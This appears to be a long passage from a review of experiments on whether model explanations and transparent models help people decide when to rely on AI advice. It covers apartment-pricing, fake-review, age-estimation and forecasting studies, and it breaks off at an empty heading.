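In their experiment with 200 people, highlighting the words that LIME considered important raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not significant. The researchers concluded that people had not simply become more willing to follow the model, since that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. This conclusion seems too strong, because each figure has a standard error of about three points and the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in self-reliance.

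### Should users answer before they see the advice?

Asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice is now standard in this research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used this design, and four, including some that tried both, showed the advice from the start.

However, asking people for a first answer may change what they do next. Someone who has already judged a case has had to look at it carefully, and may be reluctant to change their answer. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants for a first estimate, those who could see the model's internals became better at correcting its mistakes, but this version of the experiment also differed in other ways.

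Fogliato and colleagues compared the two methods in an experiment where participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants either answered before seeing the model's advice or saw it straight away. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first relied on the model at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to rely on.

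An experiment can also reveal the help in stages. In another of Cohen's studies, 27 people solved each puzzle alone, then saw the model's prediction, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. This method needs fewer participants because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. However, people had already considered the prediction and settled on an answer before they saw the explanation, which might have had more effect if shown with the prediction.

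The retailer's analysts see the score as soon as they open a transaction, so asking them for an answer before showing it would test a slightly different tool. It may be better to show the advice immediately in the main experiment and use the no-model group to estimate how often people would get each case right without it. This gives an average for each case but does not record when a particular analyst changed their mind.

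### A worked example

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 decisions, each with two options. In a hypothetical experiment, one group of users sees only the model's prediction and another also sees an explanation. An uncorrected model error counts as a loss of 5 units, and a wrong override, where the user rejects a correct prediction, counts as a loss of 1.

| | Prediction only | With explanation |
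|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong predictions corrected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| Wrong overrides | 8 | 4 |
| Uncorrected model errors | 12 | 16 |
| Total cost | 12 × 5 + 8 × 1 = 68 | 16 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 84 |

The explanation made people follow the model more often, whether or not the model was right. Accuracy was the same in both groups, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss this effect. Overall agreement rose from 84 cases to 92, which a team worried about adoption might welcome, but the total cost rose by almost a quarter. If the costs of the two kinds of error were swapped, the explanation would have reduced the total from 52 to 36.

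Accuracy can also hide the value of the person. Following the model every time would give 80 correct decisions too, so the people seem to add nothing. But it would leave all 20 errors uncorrected, at a cost of 100, and both groups did better than that. (Real costs usually depend on the type of mistake, such as a missed fraud or a blocked sale, so an actual test would count those separately.)

The proportion of errors in the test matters as well. If p is the share of predictions that are right, then

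accuracy = p × agreement with correct predictions + (1 − p) × error recovery.

Suppose people behaved as in the example, but the researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time. People's accuracy would be 65% with the prediction alone and 57.5% with the explanation, so the explanation would look harmful. If the model were right 90% of the time, the figures would be 85% and 87.5%, and the explanation would look helpful. Researchers who add extra errors to a test should therefore report agreement and recovery separately, then recalculate accuracy for the error rate they expect in use. This recalculation is valid only if people would behave the same way with a more reliable model.

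Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with similar examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature attributions, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the researchers warn that the higher score isn't evidence that people were better able to tell good advice from bad.

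### How well could an ideal user do?

When an explanation doesn't improve decisions, the explanation may be poor, or the task may have left little room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest checking the second possibility before running the test. They imagine an ideal user who knows how often each pattern of information goes with each outcome, and always makes the choice with the highest expected score. If a is the choice, s the true state of the case, u(a, s) the resulting score and v the information on the screen, then:

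- Baseline = max_a E[u(a, s)], the best expected score for someone who knows only the overall odds and has to treat every case alike.
- Benchmark = E_v[max_a E[u(a, s) | v]], the expected score for someone who makes the best possible use of the information in each case.

The benchmark minus the baseline is the most an ideal user could gain from the information. For example, suppose 20 of 100 orders are fraudulent and every correct decision scores one point. Someone who knew only this would approve everything and score 80, the baseline. Suppose also that the information on the screen lets an ideal user, at best, sort the orders into a group of 70 with 4 frauds and a group of 30 with 16. Approving the first group and declining the second would score 66 + 16 = 82, the benchmark. No explanation based on that information could be expected to raise analysts' scores above 82, so there would be little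 reason to test one on analysts who already scored 81.

By the same reasoning, an explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal user who can see the model's inputs and its prediction. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the model, the inputs and the prediction, so the explanation holds no new information about whether the order is fraudulent. A designer who adds one is assuming that real users don't make full use of what is already on the screen. This is often reasonable, since an analyst with only a minute to spare may miss something that an explanation panel could highlight.

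After calculating the benchmark, researchers can run a pilot without explanations to see how much of the useful information people already take into account. Guo, Ustun and Hullman tried this on existing data. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake reviews, people's own judgments captured little of the available information, so explanations could have helped a lot. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on judging whether product reviews were positive, most explanations added almost no information that people weren't already using. Their measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of one.

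The benchmark is harder to calculate for text and images. Every review, for example, is unique, so an ideal user who had seen the data could match each one to its answer and score perfectly. Researchers have to group similar cases first, and the benchmark depends partly on how they group them. Users may also know things that the data don't include, as a doctor does after talking to a patient. In that case, researchers can add people's unaided decisions to the ideal user's information as a rough substitute for that knowledge.

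Guo, Wu and colleagues diagnose why people fall short using a related benchmark, in which the ideal user can choose only between the person's first answer and the model's. Part of the shortfall is reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely overall. The rest is discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, the researchers calculate how well an ideal user would score if forced to follow the model as often as the real people did.

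This changed the interpretation of another experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from the American law school admission test. People relied on the model somewhat too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so people needed a way to tell which answers to doubt, and teaching them to be more sceptical in general probably wouldn't have helped much.

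### Why not just ask users?

Questionnaires cost much less than these methods, and most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included them. But a questionnaire about trust measures an attitude, which may not match how much people rely on advice. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still follow the advice because it seems the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

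Confidence can also rise without any improvement in decisions. The fraud analysts said they were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Their decisions were no better with LIME, and they did not escalate significantly fewer transactions, as more confident analysts might. In Cohen's staged study, the explanation made people more confident without helping them, whereas the prediction helped them without increasing their confidence.

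Ratings can also miss changes in behavior. Schemmer's participants rated their trust in the model about the same with and without highlighted words (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although the highlights seem to have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

User ratings are a poor way to choose between explanations. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people who received useful explanations scored significantly higher on a set of puzzles than people who received placebos, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Designers may still want ratings to find out whether a display is confusing or whether people would choose to use it.

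## Does showing users the inside of a model improve their decisions?

A display of a model's internals can't misrepresent the model, as a LIME or SHAP explanation can, so if it fails to help users, a faulty explanation method isn't the reason. The most thorough test so far is a set of four preregistered experiments on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 3,800 participants in total. It was first posted in 2018 and published in 2021 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Seeing inside a simple model helped participants predict its output but didn't improve their own price estimates. In three of the four experiments, it made them worse at correcting a large mistake by the model.

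### The apartments and the models

The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its square footage, its distance from the subway, and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

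The researchers varied how they presented the model in two ways. It used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. This made four groups, and the first two experiments added a fifth group with no model. People with the clear two-feature model could see that

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

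To keep the models comparable, the researchers left these numbers unchanged in the eight-feature version and fitted only those for the other six features. The models explained 82% of the variation in prices.

Participants practised on ten apartments and saw the true price after each estimate. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

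The last two apartments were traps. The researchers could tell from the coefficients that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, so they picked a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms and invented another with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced the invented one at about $1.5 million, which is $700,000 more than it would give the same apartment with one bathroom. (The coefficients were useful to the researchers here, since finding this weakness in a black box would have taken more work.)

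### The first two experiments

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. As the researchers had expected, people with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, where t is the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty). People who saw all eight coefficients guessed least accurately.

Contrary to another of the researchers' predictions, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box on the ten ordinary apartments (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped, because participants were less accurate on average than the model, though much more accurate than people with no model. The clear two-feature group reported more confidence in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This effect was small (Cohen's d = 0.23, or about a quarter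 of a standard deviation) and had no visible influence on their estimates.

On the three-bathroom apartment, participants who had a model guessed higher than those who didn't. Those who saw coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who saw a black box (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003; F is a statistic for comparing groups). The published analysis implies an average gap of about $37,000, or 2.5% of the model's price. Showing the coefficients therefore did some harm, but it did not make participants much more gullible.

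The results for the two-bathroom apartment are harder to interpret. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model predicted about $1.2 million. The four groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction (p = 0.379), but people who saw coefficients gave estimates significantly farther from the sale price (F(1,994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). For any estimate between the sale price and the model's prediction, moving a dollar closer to one means moving a dollar away from the other, so the discrepancy between these results would have to come from estimates outside that range.

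New York prices are unusual, and people who don't know the city might have had little basis for correcting the model. The second experiment therefore used 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to match typical American ones. This time the researchers registered a prediction that people would correct a clear model less than a black box. The three-bathroom apartment result confirmed this (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The gap was roughly $6,700 on a model price of about $150,000. The difference for the two-bathroom apartment was again not significant (p = 0.069). People again found the clear two-feature model easiest to predict (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001) but did not follow it significantly more closely (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). Their extra confidence in it shrank to almost nothing (d = 0.07).

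### Estimating before seeing the model

The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned there would be a model.

An earlier pilot had shown why this order mattered. People estimated one apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, and went on to the next apartment. Those with the clear two-feature model soon began giving first estimates close to predictions they hadn't seen yet. They had apparently learned how much the model added for each bathroom and square foot and were calculating the price themselves. This would have spoiled the measurement, although learning a usable rule of thumb could be a real benefit of a simple, readable model.

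With the new order, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Telling a further group that the black-box predictions came from a human expert also made no significant difference.

However, the planned comparison covers only two of the four model groups. An analysis of all four in the paper's appendix shows that displaying coefficients did affect weight of advice (p = 0.001), and the signs of the published statistics imply that people who saw them moved slightly further towards the model. In the corresponding analysis of the first experiment, people who saw coefficients strayed slightly further from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). Coefficients therefore seem to have small effects on how closely people follow a model, and the direction of those effects changed with the procedure.

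In this experiment, people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the model on either unusual apartment (p = 0.337 for two bathrooms and p = 0.847 for three). Perhaps they had already noticed the odd layout while making their first estimates, without a model to distract them. But the procedure had changed in several ways at once, so the researchers ran a fourth experiment to test whether failing to notice the layout was the problem.

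### Pointing out the odd apartments

All 800 participants in the fourth experiment used the two-feature model, in either its clear or its black-box version, and no longer had to guess its predictions. The researchers kept the three-bathroom apartment and invented an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half of the participants saw a message in red above each of these apartments, warning them that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account.

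Without the message, people who saw coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who used a black-box model, for the larger apartment (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) and the smaller one (t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001). The message led people to correct the model more on both apartments. Among those who saw it, the gap between clear and black-box models disappeared for the larger apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for the smaller one (p = 0.101).

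The table converts the published statistics for the 726-square-foot apartment into approximate standard deviations, which allows a comparison across experiments.

| Experiment | How much closer people stayed to the model's price when they saw coefficients |
|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2: Typical American prices | 0.34 |
| 3: Own estimate first | 0.01 |
| 4: No message | 0.37 |
| 4: With message | 0.00 |

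A significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another don't prove that the message made the difference. A rough calculation from the same statistics suggests that the message shrank the gap for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, the gap fell by about half, which could easily be chance. It is more certain that the message helped people, since it did so for both apartments (p < 0.001 for each).

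### Is information overload the reason?

The researchers suggest that coefficients give people too much to look at, so they overlook unusual details of the case. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction, and their guess was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. People who saw the transparent two-feature model guessed accurately, so their guesses were high for an apartment that the model badly overpriced. People with a black box often assumed that the prediction would reflect the apartment's odd layout and guessed too low, which gave them a more helpful anchor. But the gap between the groups remained in the fourth experiment, which removed the guessing step, so this kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

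The researchers proposed the overload explanation after seeing the results of the first three experiments. They then preregistered the fourth, but predicted only that the groups would differ, not which would do better. Afterward they reanalyzed the first two experiments and found that people shown all eight coefficients had been the worst at predicting the model's output, had strayed furthest from it in their own estimates, and had made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. This pattern appeared in both experiments, but the analysis was post hoc, so it supports the explanation less strongly than the effect of the warning message does.

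Some of the evidence fits the overload explanation badly. The clear two-feature model caused the harm in the fourth experiment even though it added only three numbers to the screen, which seems too few to overwhelm people. On the unusual three-bathroom apartment, the number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment and only a small one in the second, whereas eight coefficients should have been clearly worse than two if the amount of detail were the problem. The warning message would also have helped if people had noticed the extra bathrooms but assumed that the visible arithmetic had accounted for them. None of the experiments measured what people looked at, so they provide stronger evidence that coefficients can keep people from acting on an odd case than they do for any particular explanation of why.

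### How far do the results reach?

The participants were lay people who received a flat fee regardless of their accuracy. A property valuer with money at stake might react differently to a three-bathroom apartment the size of a studio. All four experiments also used the same linear model, and some of its details may have affected the results. For example, the eight-feature version lowered the predicted price for each additional room, to compensate for the overlap between the room count and the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants could have taken this for a mistake and distrusted the model.

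The evidence on error correction comes from very few cases. Two of the three unusual apartments were invented and had no true price, so lower estimates count as better only because the model's price was implausibly high. Results for the one real apartment were mixed. All three apartments were unusual in the same way, with too many bathrooms, and this was visible in the facts listed beside the model. The experiments didn't test faults in the model's reasoning that only the coefficients would reveal, such as the pneumonia model's prediction of lower risk for patients with asthma. Showing users the inside of a model ought to be most useful for faults of this kind.

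In the 2021 version, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues relate their design to the "broken leg problem", an old example from decision-making research. A model may predict very well who will go to the cinema each week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Similarly, participants with the two-feature model could see the number of bedrooms, which the model didn't use. Users of real tools often have information that the model lacks, so the experiment was realistic in this respect, despite its unrealistic apartments.

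### Better understanding in the admissions experiment

In other studies, showing users a model's internals did improve their understanding. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested ways of explaining a linear model that sorted graduate school applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. The model used fifteen attributes, including test scores and grades. The 199 participants were Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms. They could earn a bonus for correct answers.

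A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups saw applicants' profiles with the model's decision on each. Two of these groups also saw a "white-box" display, a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. Separately, two of the four groups used an interactive version that let them change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while the other two could only browse fixed profiles.

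Everyone then answered twelve questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. For some questions, the researchers hid the attribute names so people couldn't rely on common sense about what a university wants.

| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra minutes compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed profiles, workings hidden | 5.2 | 1.1 |
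| Fixed profiles, workings shown | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 7.1 |

People answered about one more question correctly when the display showed the model's workings, and about two more when it was interactive. The paper's text reports a significant gain for all four displays, but in the regression table the gain for fixed profiles with hidden workings, 0.55 of a question, is not significant. People who could experiment with a black box scored higher than people who saw a fixed display of the model's workings, though they also spent longer on the task. The benefits didn't depend on education or technical skill.

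The bar chart seems to have worked better than the table of eight apartment coefficients, even though the chart covered nearly twice as many attributes. This may be partly because the chart did the addition for the user.

Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants to admit or reject anyone, so their study does not show whether this understanding would improve decisions. They did ask about trust, and none of the displays changed it. Some participants said that they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, however well they understood it, or that an algorithm would miss exceptional cases. Better understanding may be enough for an applicant who wants to know how the university reached its decision, but an admissions officer would also need to recognize when the model had misjudged someone.

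### When understanding lowers the use of good advice

In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) measured both understanding and decisions. In a preregistered experiment, 509 people forecast the demand for ten products from charts of past sales, received an algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. Everyone saw the same advice. One group got no information about its source. Another learned that the algorithm simply averaged the last ten periods, which was the best possible method for these data. A third received an explanation of a neural network that produced the same forecasts.

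| | No explanation | Simple average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Average error of final forecast (units) | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People who learned about the average understood the algorithm best but made the worst forecasts, with errors 21% larger than those of people who knew nothing about it. The algorithm's average error was 66 units, so every group would have done better by copying its forecasts. Explaining the neural network led people to use the advice more but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

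Disappointment probably explains much of this. Among people who received an explanation, those who thought the algorithm was too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, and the simpler they thought it was, the less weight they gave. Thinking it was too complex made no significant difference. The clear two-feature model in the apartment experiments led to no comparable drop, perhaps because people are more impressed by a formula that prices each bathroom than by an average.

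Since the advice was always good, the experiment shows that understanding can increase under-reliance, but not whether it helps people catch mistakes.

The same researchers found that people want this information anyway. Of 450 students in an operations management class, about 95% said they would like to know how an algorithm worked if it advised them on a managerial task. The class then received advice on which spare parts to stock, and students who got an explanation of the algorithm followed its advice less often, even though the advice was optimal. *Keep It Mystic?*, by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, reports an earlier forecasting experiment in which explaining a simple but optimal algorithm also improved understanding but worsened performance.

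Something similar may happen at work. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report a field experiment with employees of a fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to its stores. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. Half of the decisions came with advice from a readable algorithm, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and half with advice from a machine learning model that employees couldn't inspect. Employees overruled the readable algorithm more often, and where the two algorithms performed about equally well, this led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. In interviews, employees described making up stories to explain the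 readable algorithm's surprising numbers and then correcting those numbers, which DeStefano and colleagues call "overconfident troubleshooting".

But the two algorithms differed in more than readability. The machine learning model used sixteen weeks of sales data along with promotions and holidays, and employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. Those differences could explain some or all of the extra acceptance.

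### Later tests, and a case where disclosure helped

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two later experiments that resemble the third apartment experiment, with 1,511 participants in all. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, first on their own and then with a model's prediction. Some also learned which variables mattered to the model overall, and others learned which ones mattered for the couple in question. Neither kind of information reliably changed weight of advice, and the effects on accuracy were small. Telling people after each prediction what the couple had decided raised weight of advice more, but didn't improve accuracy to the same degree. With this feedback, some people moved even further than the model advised, while others moved in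 the opposite direction, often after following advice that had turned out to be wrong.

Much of the newer work on readable models measures whether people understand the models, but not whether they make better decisions with them. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compared weights with decision-tree rules by asking people to predict what a model would do. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested whether 25 people could read the plots of a new kind of additive model, and compared the results with those for an older model. Everyone answered questions about the new model first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

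*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) is closer to real decision support. It tested concept bottleneck models, which identify features that a person can name, then base their prediction on those features alone. A user who sees that the model has misidentified a feature can correct it and get a new prediction. Lay people intervened more often when the model was inaccurate, which suggests the display helped them respond to its errors. Experts also intervened, to fix errors and to adjust features, but said they placed little weight on the model's predictions.

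The clearest improvement in decisions came from telling people what an algorithm takes into account. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* examined demand forecasts in which people sometimes knew something useful that the algorithm didn't, such as a store manager who knows about a street festival next weekend. Ideally, the manager would depart from the algorithm's forecast for that weekend and follow it the rest of the time. In the first experiment, people instead tended to take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, with the same weights every time, which increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used cut errors by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. A third experiment encouraged people to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only when they had information it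 lacked, which cut errors by 34%.

Telling users what information a model leaves out helps them see whether it already accounts for what they know, which bears directly on their decision. They could also work this out from a list of coefficients, but they would have to notice which feature is missing. A fraud analyst who has just spoken to a customer on the phone may find it more useful to read that the score ignores phone calls than to see the weight of every input.

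## Do explanations of single predictions add anything to the prediction itself?

Most interpretability features explain one prediction at a time instead of showing the whole model. In controlled experiments with lay people, these explanations have usually added little to the benefit of seeing the prediction. This is easy to miss because discussions of the research often merge three claims:

- A model's prediction helps people decide better than they would alone. The evidence for this is strong.
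- An explanation helps beyond the prediction. On average it doesn't seem to, though results vary a lot between experiments.
- A person and a model together beat the better of the two. On average they do worse, but there are clear exceptions.

### Fake hotel reviews

One of the best results for explanations comes from an early experiment. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. The model was a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. The explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words in each review that had the largest weights in the model, so the shaded words were necessarily ones the model relied on.

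| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding a heatmap to the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but adding a single sentence about the model's accuracy instead raised it slightly more. People working alone did no better than chance, and those who saw only the prediction were not told how accurate the model was.

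Much of the gain seems to have come from people following the model more often, as the reanalysis with random highlights suggested. They followed it on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with a heatmap of random words, both significantly more often than with the prediction alone. The difference between the two heatmaps was also significant, so the content of the explanation mattered somewhat. However, the published figures imply that people with the real heatmap followed the model about 79% of the time when it was right and 74% when it was wrong. They corrected only about a quarter of its mistakes, and would have been much more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

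People were also easily persuaded by an accuracy figure. They followed the model more often when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. This effect disappeared when the message added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times.

Showing participants highlighted words without any prediction helped slightly, but this benefit may have depended on the three practice reviews. One of those reviews was a fake that used "my" many times, and one participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

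### When the model is no better than its users

In all the similar studies that Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the model alone did better than people, whether or not they had its help. Users would therefore have done best by always accepting its predictions. To find out whether explanations help people decide when to agree with a model, the researchers chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as people.

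They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with around 100 in each condition. In the first task, participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive, and in the second they did the same for 50 book reviews. In the third, they answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Participants saw the correct answer after every case. In the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus if their accuracy passed 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the model.

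One group saw the prediction with a confidence score. The other groups also saw explanations, which came in three kinds:

- Support for the predicted answer only, such as highlighted words in a review.
- Support for the model's top two answers.
- An adaptive version, which supported both answers when the model's confidence was low and only the predicted answer otherwise.

LIME produced the highlights for the reviews. Since no automatic method gave sensible explanations of the law school questions, the researchers wrote short arguments themselves.

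On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. With the prediction and confidence score they reached 89%, which beat the model's 84%. When they also saw an explanation of the predicted answer, they scored 88%, which was not a significant change (p = 0.24). Adding explanations did not significantly improve people's scores over showing the prediction and confidence score alone in any of the three tasks. The researchers also tried hand-chosen highlights in the reviews, in case LIME's explanations were too poor to help, but people did no better with them.

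The averages hide the kind of trade-off in the earlier worked example. For the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for the book reviews, people corrected the model's mistakes slightly more often with explanations. The researchers suggest most of those mistakes were obvious, so people may have learned to rely on the model less.

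Despite the number of participants, the evidence about mistakes is limited because the model was wrong on only 8 reviews in each set and 7 questions. One or two unusual cases could have affected the results. The test was also strict because the confidence score already gave people a reason to doubt some predictions, so an explanation might still have beaten a prediction shown alone.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), by Alufaisan and colleagues, compared people's decisions with no model, with predictions alone, and with predictions and an explanation. Participants chose between two outcomes using real data. The predictions tended to improve their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

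### Do people notice a faulty explanation?

If people use explanations to judge predictions, a bad explanation should make them trust a prediction less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers who guessed people's ages from photographs. The predictions always came from the same model, but the heatmaps explaining them varied in quality. One set came from that model. Another came from a model the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, so these heatmaps often highlighted the background as well as the face. A third set was random and marked areas around the edge of the picture.

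| Condition | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 10.0 |
| Model alone | 8.5 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and real heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction and heatmap from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI character named "Pat" | 8.0 |

Seeing a prediction made people more accurate. Adding a heatmap to explain the prediction made no further significant difference, and real heatmaps did no better than giving the model a name and a picture. People who saw faulty heatmaps did not depart significantly more from the model's predictions, even when those predictions were poor. Participants rated the explanations as fairly reasonable, giving the real heatmaps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71.

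Some participants did notice the problem. One wrote that the model had done badly at recognizing faces, but that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Ignoring the random heatmaps and using the predictions was the right choice in this experiment, because the predictions were good and anyone can check roughly whether 35 is a plausible age for a face. In real use, though, a heatmap that highlights the wall might be the only warning that the model relies on the wrong things.

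The results also don't rule out moderate effects. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference in accuracy, but the gap between the prediction alone and the real heatmap was only 0.4 years. Random heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's without the researchers being able to distinguish the shift from chance.

Random heatmaps clearly increased agreement in Lai and Tan's experiment, but not in Chu and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Chu and colleagues told everyone who saw the model's predictions how well it performed. If explanations increase agreement mostly by making a model seem competent, they should have less effect on people who already know how competent it is. None of these experiments tested this directly, and the two tasks differ in many other ways.

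### Are some types of explanation better?

Other kinds of explanation might help users even if highlighted words and heatmaps don't. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared showing people only the prediction with adding one of four kinds of explanation: how much each input matters to the model in general, how much each input contributed to that prediction, similar past cases, or counterfactuals. They tested whether each kind helped people understand the model, recognize when its predictions were uncertain, and trust it when trust was warranted.

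The researchers ran the comparison on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main type of tree in an area of forest. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then with the model's prediction. The researchers picked these tasks because 83% of people in a pilot said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

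The explanations' effects differed greatly between the tasks. In the forest task, many explanations achieved none of the three goals. This makes sense, because someone who knows nothing about trees can't tell whether elevation is a good reason to predict spruce. However, the researchers did not vary knowledge itself, and the tasks also used different data and models. People who say they know about crime may also only have stronger opinions about it. The result is a good reason to test explanations on people who know the subject, but it doesn't prove that they will benefit.

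*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared more types of explanation with fewer people. A virtual agent suggested answers to 286 Mechanical Turk workers as they answered common-sense questions about short stories. Each worker saw one of seven types of explanation or none, with about 36 people per group. The agent was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions, and its explanations supported even its wrong suggestions. The researchers wrote all the explanations, so these were probably clearer than a real system's.

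The researchers favour counterfactuals, which described how the story would have to change to make the second most likely answer correct. These scored 177 points on a 30-question survey about how understandable and useful the explanations were, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for probability scores. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, how often they accepted the agent's suggestions, or how long they took. The survey comparison with the no-explanation group is also odd, because those people rated explanations they never received.

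People who gave higher survey scores answered slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15. The groups were too small for the experiment to show that all seven types are equally good.

Preferences were similarly misleading in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. On the law school questions, 63% of people found the model's help useful when it came with adaptive explanations, compared with 45% when it came with only a confidence score, but accuracy was about the same in both cases.

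### Combining the experiments

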